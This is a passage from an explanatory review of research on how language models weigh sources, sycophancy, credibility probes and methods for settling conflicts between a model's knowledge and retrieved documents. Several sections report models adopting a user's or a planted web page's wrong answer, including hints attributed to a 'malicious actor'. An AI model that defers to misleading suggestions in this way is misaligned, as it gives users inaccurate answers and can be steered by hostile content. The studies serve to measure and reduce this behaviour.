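Setting the disputed claim aside doesn't help if the same bias affects the remaining claims. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. When Ann sets that question aside, she still thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer. Elga welcomes this result because it means people needn't suspend judgment on every controversial issue. But if one bias has shaped all of Ann's views, she will dismiss Beth just as easily when Beth is right. Kelly adds that Ann's verdict may depend on what she learns first. If she had started with the many moral questions on which they agree, she might have accepted Beth as a peer and then been unable to demote her. Using all the remaining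 claims at once avoids this dependence on order but doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions overall but tends to believe manufacturers, and a product-testing website is right on all 50 of its claims. The model disagrees with 40 of them. The agreement formula gives the website a reliability of 0, and leaving out one disputed claim raises this only to 0.007. Christensen's 2019 paper describes a similar problem. Isaac loathes his country's president and believes the president is a habitual liar. His loathing may distort both this belief and, equally, his assessment of how reliable he and the president's defenders are.

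Leaving out all the product claims would remove this bias, but the estimate would then cover only the website's reliability on other subjects. Someone would still have to check some of its product claims without using the model's beliefs.

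## How models weigh sources when left to themselves

Models tend to follow credible sources more than doubtful ones, but how far they follow a source often has little to do with how often it is right. Judging sources by a model's beliefs, which takes a known-answer set, closed-book readings and a lot of arithmetic, would be unnecessary if models already weighted each source by its reliability.

### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

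*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, from October 2026, has the most exact measurements so far. The researchers took four-option questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and added the hint "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". The researchers picked X whether or not it was right, and chose questions so that the probability the models gave X without a hint was spread evenly from 0 to 1.

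The researchers tested three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, on 800 questions each. The models reasoned in writing before answering. To estimate the probability of each answer, the researchers had Qwen and Gemma answer every question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each hint (200 times for SmolLM3).

A hint raised the log-odds of X by about the same amount on average for any initial probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Over all 800 questions, the dog's hints raised the log-odds by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, while the professor's raised them by 3.86 and 3.42. A friend's hints had almost the same effect as the dog's.

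Suppose Qwen gives the four answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the dog picks the last one. A rise of 2.40 in log-odds multiplies the odds of that answer by 11, from 1:9 to 11:9, which raises its probability to 0.55. The other three keep their proportions and fall to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The models' actual answers matched this pattern closely. When the size of the shift was fitted to each question, the pattern predicted them with 95 to 99% less error than assuming the hint changes nothing.

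The size of the shift varied a lot between questions, but much less between sources on the same question. When the dog's hint had a strong effect, the friend's usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Much of a hint's influence therefore depends on the question and the suggested answer, whoever gives the hint.

### When the prompt states the source's accuracy

It is hard to say whether 2.40 is too much for a dog, because the prompt doesn't say how often the dog is right. The researchers therefore gave Qwen and Gemma hints from an "independent predictor" with a stated accuracy of r, which picks evenly among the three wrong options when it errs. If X is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If X is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. The log-odds of X should therefore change by the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

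log(3r/(1 − r))

This is zero for a predictor that is right 25% of the time and negative for a worse one. If a predictor is never right, the answer it names must be wrong. The table compares this benchmark with each model's average shifts on 200 questions.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
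| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 100% | +∞ | 2.10 | 4.41 |

Gemma and Qwen both moved towards the answer of a predictor that guesses at random. They did the same when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which in effect ruled out its answer. Gemma then chose that answer 73% of the time and Qwen 79%, compared with 49% for both models without a hint.

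Inverting the formula gives the accuracy that would justify each shift. Gemma's shifts would suit predictors that are right 60 to 73% of the time, whether the stated accuracy was 0% or 100%. Qwen's correspond to accuracies of 71 to 96%. Qwen's shift was about right at a stated accuracy of 95%, but only because it gave so much weight to every source.

The models can move away from an answer. When a hint said that a professor thinks the answer is *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But they don't seem to infer that a source with below-chance accuracy is evidence against the answer it gives.

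Explicit warnings were only partly effective. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by 0.44 in both models. When hints appeared in a mock web page, telling the model not to rely on the page's suggested answer reduced the shift by 1.0 to 2.0, but shifts of about 1.0 to 2.1 remained. In Gemma, without a warning, putting the dog's hint in the web page increased its shift from 1.91 to 3.18.

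These are very small models, and the researchers leave open whether large ones respond in the same way.

### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The usual explanation is that training rewards models for pleasing people. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, also from October 2026, argues that models treat a user's opinion mainly like any other information in the prompt, and give it too much weight.

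The study tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions they could answer correctly unaided. It added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option and varied who endorsed it. Experts, textbooks and groups of independent sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own opinion did. The user had more influence than a neutral third party. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive, and for most models a user's report that the tool had returned an answer worked nearly as well. When a source and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the more credible source.

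To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them in some prompts that only a private grader would see the answer. This made little difference to how often the models adopted the user's wrong answer.

The two October studies measure different things, but both found that models move towards a suggested answer even when the source has no special authority, and move further when the source seems more credible. In the sycophancy study, models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%, but the researchers didn't calculate how much the models should have followed each source. The questions had up to ten options, so even a source with 20% accuracy was better than guessing. The study therefore doesn't show whether frontier models would ignore a source that did no better than chance. Models can follow reliable sources more,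 as they did in this study, and still follow poor sources far too much, as Qwen and Gemma did.

Other current models also respond unevenly. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Claude adopted wrong answers no more often at a stated accuracy of 50% than at 20%, but did so more often at 90%.

A model that rarely changes its answers can look discerning on a sycophancy test. In the sycophancy study, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% of the time. When the suggestions came from credible sources, Opus 5 still adopted only 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the suggestion was right on half the questions in this comparison. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy reduced deference to credible sources as well as to the user.

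Some evidence suggests that sycophancy and deference to credible sources partly share a mechanism. Researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to zero, choosing them using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples.

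### Which sources models prefer

Most real sources don't come with a stated accuracy, so a model has to rely on the type of source. *Whose Facts Win?* tested this with facts about invented people, buildings and organisations, so the models could have no beliefs about those facts. Each of 13 open models saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how the probability of each version changed when they added a source to it, and showed each pair in both orders.

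All the models preferred information with a source to information without one. When both versions had a source, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

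The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models favoured the same source in their answers as in their behaviour, but more strongly in their answers. In 38, their answers favoured the other source. A model's rating of a source is therefore an uncertain guide to how it will use that source.

It is sensible to prefer a civil registry to a stranger for a date of birth, but popularity is a poor substitute for reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how far models changed their beliefs correlated only weakly with the source's popularity (0.07) and reliability (0.03). In a further analysis, the changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own reliability ratings, but only 0.089 with an external reliability score. So the models acted on their opinions of the sources to some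 extent, but those opinions were often wrong. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at distinguishing reliable sources.

Models do much better when the prompt contains a source's past record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models saw the history of their interactions with four other agents and had to identify the most reliable one. Most models succeeded more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. On a much harder set, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 85%, while two small Qwen models scored 40 to 52.5%. Guessing would give 25%. The task only requires ranking the agents, though, so a model could do it perfectly and still give the best agent far too much weight.

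Models also tend to trust human experts more than they trust other models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answer of a group of experts, friends or other language models. The group was right half the time. When nine experts gave a wrong answer on a reading comprehension question, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the group was nine language models. On moral questions the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

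The models didn't necessarily trust experts too much, because nothing in a prompt revealed that the experts were no better than a coin toss. In Llama 3.3 70B, nine experts with a wrong answer shifted the log-odds by 7.97, and nine language models with a wrong answer shifted them by 3.70. If errors within each group were independent, these shifts would be correct for experts who are each right 71% of the time and language models that are each right 60% of the time. Neither accuracy is an unreasonable assumption. Language models also share many errors, which is a good reason to give nine of them less weight than nine independent people.

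In a second experiment, the two sources were a human and a language model that gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their own answer. When they did, they moved towards the human 81 to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 28 to 40% of the time if the human was a friend.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models discount reports from unnamed sources. Jhang gave models extra information that made a conclusion either more or less likely, and introduced it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

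In 13 of 15 model set-ups, all except gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less after the second wording. A smaller change is reasonable, since an anonymous speaker may be wrong. But in the seven set-ups where Jhang reports this comparison, the second wording also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction. Reversing the change would be reasonable only if the speaker were wrong more often than right. The test data include only the direction in which each piece of information points, so they can't show whether the change shrank by the right amount.

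### Credibility inside the network

A model's activations contain information about how credible a text looks. This information can influence the model even when it is unrelated to whether the text is true.

In June 2026, *Trust, but Don't Verify* examined how models weigh sources, using invented workplace conversations in which four people gave conflicting estimates. One of them described a plausible method and sometimes added impossible statistics. In one case, a survey of 2,400 customers supposedly put retention between 74.97% and 75.03%, but the real margin for a sample of that size would be more than 50 times as wide.

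When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed this claim on its own, it identified the problem every time. In the group conversation, it questioned the statistic in its written reasoning only 15% of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases it still endorsed the source. Other models with visible reasoning questioned the statistic in 12 to 29% of cases and still endorsed the source in roughly half to three quarters of those.

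The researchers then trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. One probe learned to distinguish an appropriate method from impressive but irrelevant jargon, and the other to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. They trained each probe on one subject, such as customer retention, and tested it on another, such as public health. A probe that passes this test must have learned something more general than the vocabulary of a single subject.

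| What the probe distinguishes | AUROC, Qwen 32B | AUROC, OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate method from irrelevant jargon | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the two methods used entirely different wording while the statistics differed by only a few characters. But this doesn't fully explain the result. When the models read the claim on its own, probes could separate valid from impossible statistics, although the direction of the difference varied between subjects. In the group conversation, the probes did little better than chance. The models seem able to check the numbers but usually don't when they have several sources to combine. There could still be a signal in a form the probes couldn't detect.

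Prompts that asked for statistical checks had mixed results. The researchers conclude that these prompts made models sceptical of valid and invalid evidence alike, but this seems to understate how well some models told the two apart. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source being tested, a request to verify the statistics reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. Sonnet 4.5 was less discerning, with reductions of 0.15 and 0.17. A checklist that named the exact errors made Qwen trust both impossible and valid statistics more.

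A publisher's name can have an even stronger effect than a text's style. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the name at the top, and measured a model's log-odds of answering "yes" when asked whether the screenshot showed a credible, trustworthy news source. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds averaged 6.32 for *The New York Times*, 3.91 for the BBC, 1.48 for the *Daily Mail* and −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, but with only eight outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. The model also clearly overrated the *Daily Mail*.

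Liao and Cao copied activations from one outlet's screenshot into the processing of another's to find where the model forms this judgment. Copying in the early layers had almost no effect. From layer 19 of 28, the credibility score began to move toward the copied outlet's score, and the shift was clear by layer 21. A model from a different family showed the same transition at about the same relative depth.

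The experiment also varied how well the articles cited their evidence. Articles with anonymous sources and sensational wording still scored 1.58 under a respected outlet's name, while well-sourced articles scored −1.00 under a disreputable one. Overall, the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing. Relying mainly on the name is partly justified, because the model was asked about the news source. When asked directly about the quality of the sourcing, the model could recognise good sourcing and almost ignored the name. Shifting the model's activations reduced the name's influence by 41%, but a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%.

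Ordinary writing style gives a weaker signal. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether readers had found a customer's account trustworthy. The best probes were right 62 to 67% of the time. These figures are on the high side, since each is the best result from many separate parts of the network. The labels also recorded readers' impressions of the accounts rather than whether they were true.

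### Judging by the label and judging by the claims

A model that trusts a page because of its name or style relies on what it has learned about similar sources. It can judge a source this way before the source makes any claims, and on subjects the model knows nothing about. But a website can copy a newspaper's logo or a scientist's vocabulary without becoming more accurate.

Belief-based trust requires claims that the model can assess. But it can work for a website the model has never heard of, and a good logo doesn't make the model trust a site that keeps getting facts wrong.

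One can test whether a model's trust depends on a source's name or on what the source says by changing one, keeping the other fixed, and seeing whether trust changes. Trust can depend on both, since models respond to names and also, as in Caticha and colleagues' experiment, to agreement with their own opinions.

A source's label can also provide a starting estimate of its reliability, to be combined with the estimate from its claims. Suppose similar websites have an average reliability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and 100 claims from this one give an estimate of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.08. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives 0.73. With only ten claims, the standard error would be about 0.26 and the combined estimate would be 0.78. The starting figure should come from the measured records of similar sites. A model's impression of a logo is much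 weaker evidence, and combining it with the model's beliefs may count the same evidence twice, because both come from its training.

### How training can teach a model whom to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed how training can affect which sources a model trusts. They trained a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, on questions and answers about famous people, with the names replaced by meaningless aliases. Other training texts defined the aliases, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition contained one of two random strings, which served as labels for two sources. Definitions with the first string always fitted the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

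In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. This time all the definitions were true, whichever string they contained. The model still answered later questions about an alias better when its definition contained the string that had been reliable in the first stage. It had learned to absorb more from one source than from the other, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for doing so. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the model learns how to learn without any method designed to teach it that.

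The effect was small but consistent. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters, and it grew with model size and with how well the string predicted whether a definition was true. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new string than on those with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

The experiment concerns what a model stores during training, not how it weighs a document in a prompt, but it still matters for belief-based trust. If a model absorbed more from one group of newspapers during training, it will later agree with them more often, including where they were wrong. Their agreement with the model then partly reflects how much it absorbed from them.

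Training with rewards may explain why the small models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* followed even useless sources. If training gives a reward R for choosing the suggested answer, and a penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its original behaviour, then in theory the model does best by adding R/β to the log-odds of every suggested answer, whoever suggests it. With R = 1 and β = 0.6, the increase is 1.67.

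The researchers tried this with a tiny network and two artificial sources. One source guessed at random, and the other answered about 47.5% of the four-choice questions correctly. Before it was trained with rewards, the network correctly ignored the random source and gave some weight to the better one. After it was rewarded equally for following either source, it also moved substantially towards the random source's answers, though it still gave more weight to the better source. Qwen and Gemma behave similarly, but the researchers had no access to those models' training and can't confirm that the cause is the same.

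Different training might help. *Trust, but Don't Verify* suggests including examples in which some premises are false and the model has to check them, because published statistics are nearly always consistent and so do little to teach a model to check.

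## Deciding what to believe when the model and the source disagree

For a disputed claim, the judge now has two numbers: the model's calibrated closed-book belief p, and the source's reliability r, estimated from its other claims. On a yes-or-no question, it takes one addition to combine them. If the source asserts the claim:

log-odds of the new belief = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(r/(1 − r))

If the source denies the claim, the second term is subtracted instead.

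Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 0.8, which is 1.39 in log-odds, and a source that is right 70% of the time denies it. Subtracting the source's log-odds of being right, 0.85, leaves 0.54, which is a probability of 0.63, so the model should still think the claim is probably true. A source that is right 90% of the time subtracts 2.20 and leaves a probability of 0.31, so the model should change its answer. In general, when a source disagrees on a yes-or-no question, the model should keep its answer only if the probability it gives that answer is higher than the probability that the source is right.

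Overconfidence can therefore reverse the decision. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to claims that are true only 80% of the time, disagreement from the 90% reliable source lowers its belief only to 0.68, and the model keeps an answer it should have given up.

With more than two options, the result also depends on which answer the source gives. The updated probabilities come from multiplying the model's probability for that answer by the source's accuracy, r, multiplying each of the others by (1 − r)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, and the source is right 80% of the time. If the source gives the model's second choice, that answer rises from 0.28 to 0.82. If it gives one of the answers at 0.01, that answer rises only to 0.11, and the model's first choice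 stays ahead at 0.63.

The reliability estimate has a margin of error. The website judged on 100 claims had an estimated reliability of 0.70, but plausible values ran from 0.54 to 0.86. Its denial would lower a belief of 0.8 to 0.77 if its reliability were 0.54, and to 0.39 if it were 0.86. The average, 0.70, is still the right figure to use for a single claim, but when the results differ this much, it may be worth checking more of the website's claims first.

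### The independence assumption

The addition rule is correct only if the model's and the source's errors are independent. Suppose the model is right on 80% of claims and the source on 90%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between probes on different models. When the two agree, they are right 93% of the time, rather than the 97% the rule gives. When they disagree, the model is right 24% of the time, rather than 31%. So when the two tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than the rule implies, and the model should move further towards the more accurate source when they disagree.

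Sources can also depend on each other. If two websites that are each right 70% of the time deny a claim to which the model assigns a probability of 0.8, the rule lowers that probability to 0.42. But if one website copied the other, they count as a single source, and the probability should fall only to 0.63.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin should expect heads half the time, and so should someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 tosses. But one more head should raise the first person's estimate to 60% and the second person's to only 51%.

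Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measure this difference in language models. They call the current prediction the *content* of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its *weight*. They gave models evidence about a coin, added 16 new tosses and asked for an estimate. By varying the share of heads in the old evidence (π) and in the new tosses (κ), they could fit the equation:

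new estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

The weight is then w = m × a/S, where m is the number of new tosses. For example, an ideal reasoner who starts with no opinion about the coin and sees 64 tosses before the 16 new ones has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82. This gives w = 64, which correctly matches the number of earlier tosses.

The nine open models in the study, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, often treated the 64 tosses as worth far more or far fewer than 64 new tosses. The 64 were worth 20 to 53 new tosses when the prompt listed every outcome, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The result also depended on the question, as the largest model treated the same totals as worth 9 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100, and 25 when asked how likely the next toss was to be heads.

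Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of the evidence behind a belief and instead re-estimate the amount from the text each time. Three of the models came much closer to the correct weight when they reasoned before answering. They wrote out the counts first, then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a full list or as totals. Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list.

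In another version, the prompt gave a source's past accuracy and its report of the coin's probability. A good reasoner would discount the report from the start and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Only one of six models did both.

All these beliefs came from evidence about coins in the prompt, so beliefs about facts learned in training may behave differently. For a yes-or-no claim, you can apply the log-odds rule without knowing how much evidence is behind the model's belief, provided the source's evidence is independent of what the model already knows. But a belief based on little evidence is more likely to change after a search, so two claims that the model gives a probability of 0.6 may not be equally worth looking up.

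Weight also matters for a source's rating, because the rating is a belief about how often the source is right. One website may have been right on 7 of 10 claims and another on 70 of 100, and a system might record both as 70% reliable. If each website then gets five more claims wrong, their ratings should fall to 47% and 66%. The system should therefore store the counts and have software calculate the ratings.

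### Letting the model choose, or choosing by rule

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares two simpler ways of settling a conflict. In *self-guided confidence reasoning*, the model itself decides. The explicit version has three steps.

1. The model answers from memory.
2. In a separate prompt, it answers from the document.
3. It reasons in writing about how well its own knowledge supports the first answer and whether the document is reliable, then chooses.

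In the implicit version, the prompt warns the model that the document may be wrong, and the model gives only a final answer.

*Rule-based confidence reasoning* also starts with an answer from memory and an answer from the document, but software picks between them. The most successful rule keeps the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and otherwise takes the document's answer. Another rule takes whichever answer has the higher average token probability.

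The study tested every question once with a correct document and once with a wrong one, and scored each model by its average accuracy across the two. A wrong document can't help with a question the model doesn't know, so the maximum score depends on the model's own knowledge. GPT-4o answered 70.8% of the questions correctly without a document, so it could score at most 85.4%.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
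|---|---|---|---|
| Document added to the prompt, no special method | 51.0 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| Threshold on the model's confidence | 58.7 | 66.9 | 74.3 |
| Better of the two self-guided versions | 55.7 | 69.5 | 78.1 |

The stronger models did best when they made the choice themselves, while the weakest did best with a rule. In one example, Llama was asked which city Richard Daley had led as mayor for 21 years and was given a document that wrongly said Philadelphia. Llama correctly wrote that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but added that it had no information about other cities and answered Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues then trained Llama to prefer its own reasoning that led to right answers over reasoning that led to wrong ones. This raised the explicit version's score from 53.5 to 62.4, but the training requires questions with known answers.

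Under the log-odds rule, the threshold for a yes-or-no question should equal the source's reliability, so no single threshold suits every source. Which method is more accurate also depends on the share of documents that are right. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini with the threshold rule answered 89.6% correctly when given correct documents and 77.0% when given wrong ones. Without a special method, it answered 96.0% and 12.3% correctly. The threshold rule was far more accurate overall in the study, where half the documents were wrong, but it would be less accurate in a collection where more than about 91% of the documents were right.

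### Setting an explicit prior for the source

Pham Van and Tran prove a general version of this point. If collections differ only in their share of right documents, any fixed rule's score plotted against that share is a straight line. The best possible score for someone who knows the share is a curve, and no fixed rule's line rises above it. Their system therefore has a setting, π, for the probability that an answer from the documents is right.

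1. The model states what it knows about the facts in the document, once with its most probable wording and five times with random sampling. A statement that recurs in more of the six runs is probably firmer knowledge.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each statement is true.
3. The model reads the question, the document and these statements, and reports separately what the document says and what it knows itself.
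4. A trained classifier gives each candidate answer a probability of being right.
5. Software adjusts the log-odds of every answer that came from the document by adding log(π/(1 − π)) − log(π₀/(1 − π₀)). Here π₀ is the share of right documents in the classifier's training data, which was 0.25.
6. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 0.5, and otherwise abstains.

Suppose the classifier gives the document's answer a probability of 0.4. The adjustment raises this to 0.86 if the user sets π to 0.75, and lowers it to 0.18 if the user sets π to 0.1.

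The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so abstaining doesn't change it. On questions with right, incomplete, wrong and contradictory documents, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative, and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 27.5. When half the documents were right and half wrong, it led by 21.3 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama. The lead disappeared as the share of right documents approached 100%, because following the document is then the best policy.

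The results were worse on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of the questions scored −9.5. One reason is that the researchers had set π to 0.25 in advance, about twice the true share of right documents. The classifier was also badly calibrated on the new material, giving answers an average probability of 0.49 when only 18% were right. The adjustment in the fifth step is exact only if the probabilities it starts from are calibrated.

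The system doesn't estimate π itself. The reliability calculated from agreement and disagreement could supply it, one source at a time.

### When both answers may be wrong

When the model and the source disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. On an open question, both can be wrong, and in that case any method that only chooses between them will give a wrong answer.

*UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four cases, depending on whether the model, the document, both or neither can supply a relevant answer. In its framework, the model should abstain when neither can. When both can but their answers conflict, the model should follow the document, because the study assumes that every document is factually correct. Without that assumption, choosing between the answers requires estimating whether each is right.

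Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, do this with hidden states. Their system, SABER, works as follows.

1. It saves the model's hidden state after reading only the question.
2. The model reasons its way to an answer three times from memory and three times from the document alone.
3. The model rereads each line of reasoning to evaluate it, and SABER averages the hidden states from this step, separately for memory and document.
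4. Two small predictors, trained on questions with known answers, estimate the probability that each answer is right.
5. If only one probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5, SABER gives that answer. If both are above it, SABER gives the more probable one. If neither is, it abstains or, where an answer is required, gives the more probable one anyway.

The main score averages accuracy on two groups of questions, those where only the document's answer is right and those where only the model's own answer is right. A method that always trusts one side scores about 50. Across four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, SABER beat the best method that didn't require fine-tuning the model by an average of 15.4 points on this score. It led by only 3.4 points in overall accuracy, so most of its advantage is in resolving conflicts.

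SABER also made fewer mistakes than prompting methods when it could abstain. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 65.0% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The best prompting method answered 59.8% and got 28.8% of those wrong. The hidden states saved after the reasoning contributed more than the one saved after the question.

Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the predictors on the same five collections of questions. Since probes often get worse on new subjects, anyone using the predictors elsewhere would first need to test them there on questions with known answers. SABER also assesses each answer without using the source's past record, so a website's 50 earlier errors wouldn't count against its next claim.

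| Method | Uses the source's reliability | Can abstain | What it needs known answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds rule | Yes | Yes | Calibration |
| Self-guided reasoning | No | Only if the prompt allows it | Nothing, unless the model gets extra training |
| Confidence threshold | Only through the choice of threshold | No | Choosing the threshold |
| Explicit prior | Yes | Yes | Training the network and the classifier |
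| SABER | No | Yes | Training the two predictors |

The log-odds rule is the easiest to check and the only one that works with just the numbers already calculated. But it considers only the source's answer and track record. If the document contains an argument, a strong model that reasons about it may find an error that no rating of the source would reveal.

### Searching further or abstaining

A system can also look for more evidence before deciding. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses two confidence signals, certainty and consistency, to decide how much to search. If the model is certain and consistent, it checks the claim from memory. If it is consistent but uncertain, it considers what information is missing and then searches for it. It puts the most effort into claims on which it is neither certain nor consistent.

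The benefit of searching only when confidence is low depends on how much searching is allowed. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) compares this policy with simple alternatives, such as retrieving the same number of passages for every question or choosing the number at random. With a limit of half a passage per question on average, the confidence-based policy was more accurate in all seven main tests, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With a limit of one passage or more, it kept a substantial lead in only two tests, both of which used Wikipedia, where retrieved passages often turned the model's correct answers into wrong ones. The policy also requires a closed-book answer to every question, but a judge that already takes closed-book readings has done that work.

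Confidence is a riskier guide to when to stop searching. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) has a model give an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 before any retrieval and again after each further step. Only the first score is made without retrieved text, so a persuasive false passage could raise later scores and end the search.

The log-odds rule can estimate whether a search is worthwhile. On a yes-or-no question, another source can change the model's answer only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's current belief in that answer. If that belief is 63%, a source that is right 90% of the time would raise the expected accuracy from 63% to 90%, while a source that is right 60% of the time would never change the answer.

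Whether the system should answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). When L is 1, this gives the 0.5 threshold that Pham Van and Tran use. The system would then have no reason to abstain on a yes-or-no question, because one answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. For a medical dose, a mistake might do four times as much harm as a right answer does good, and the threshold would be 0.8. The table applies the 0.8 threshold to a source that denies the model's claim.

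| Model's belief | Source's reliability | Belief after the denial | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.93 | Keep the model's answer |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.11 | Adopt the source's answer |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.31 | Search further, or abstain |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 | Search further, or abstain |

When the source is 90% reliable, its answer has a probability of 0.69, which is too low to act on. If another independent source that is only 65% reliable supported it, the probability would rise to 0.81, just above the threshold. A fairly weak source can therefore be worth consulting when mistakes have serious consequences, even though it couldn't change which answer is more likely. If no other source is available, the system can still report both answers and mark the more likely one.

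### When the source is a supervisor

The same conflict arises when a developer trains a model on answers from a source, here called the supervisor, that is less accurate than the model. Training on those answers changes the model's weights, which a document in a prompt does not do, so starting a new conversation won't restore the earlier belief unless the developer has kept a copy of the old model.

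Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on right answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on right answers. They measured how much of the difference between the two models the student recovered:

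share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(accuracy after training on right answers − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the difference between the supervisor and the large model.

A student trained in the ordinary way learns some of the supervisor's mistakes. To reduce this, the researchers added a *confidence loss*, which also rewards the student for agreeing with itself. In effect, it changes the probability the student learns to give from the supervisor's label w to:

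target = (1 − α)w + αs

Here, s is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The cut-off for rounding changes from batch to batch so that half the examples round up. α sets how much the student's answer counts, and for the largest students it rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

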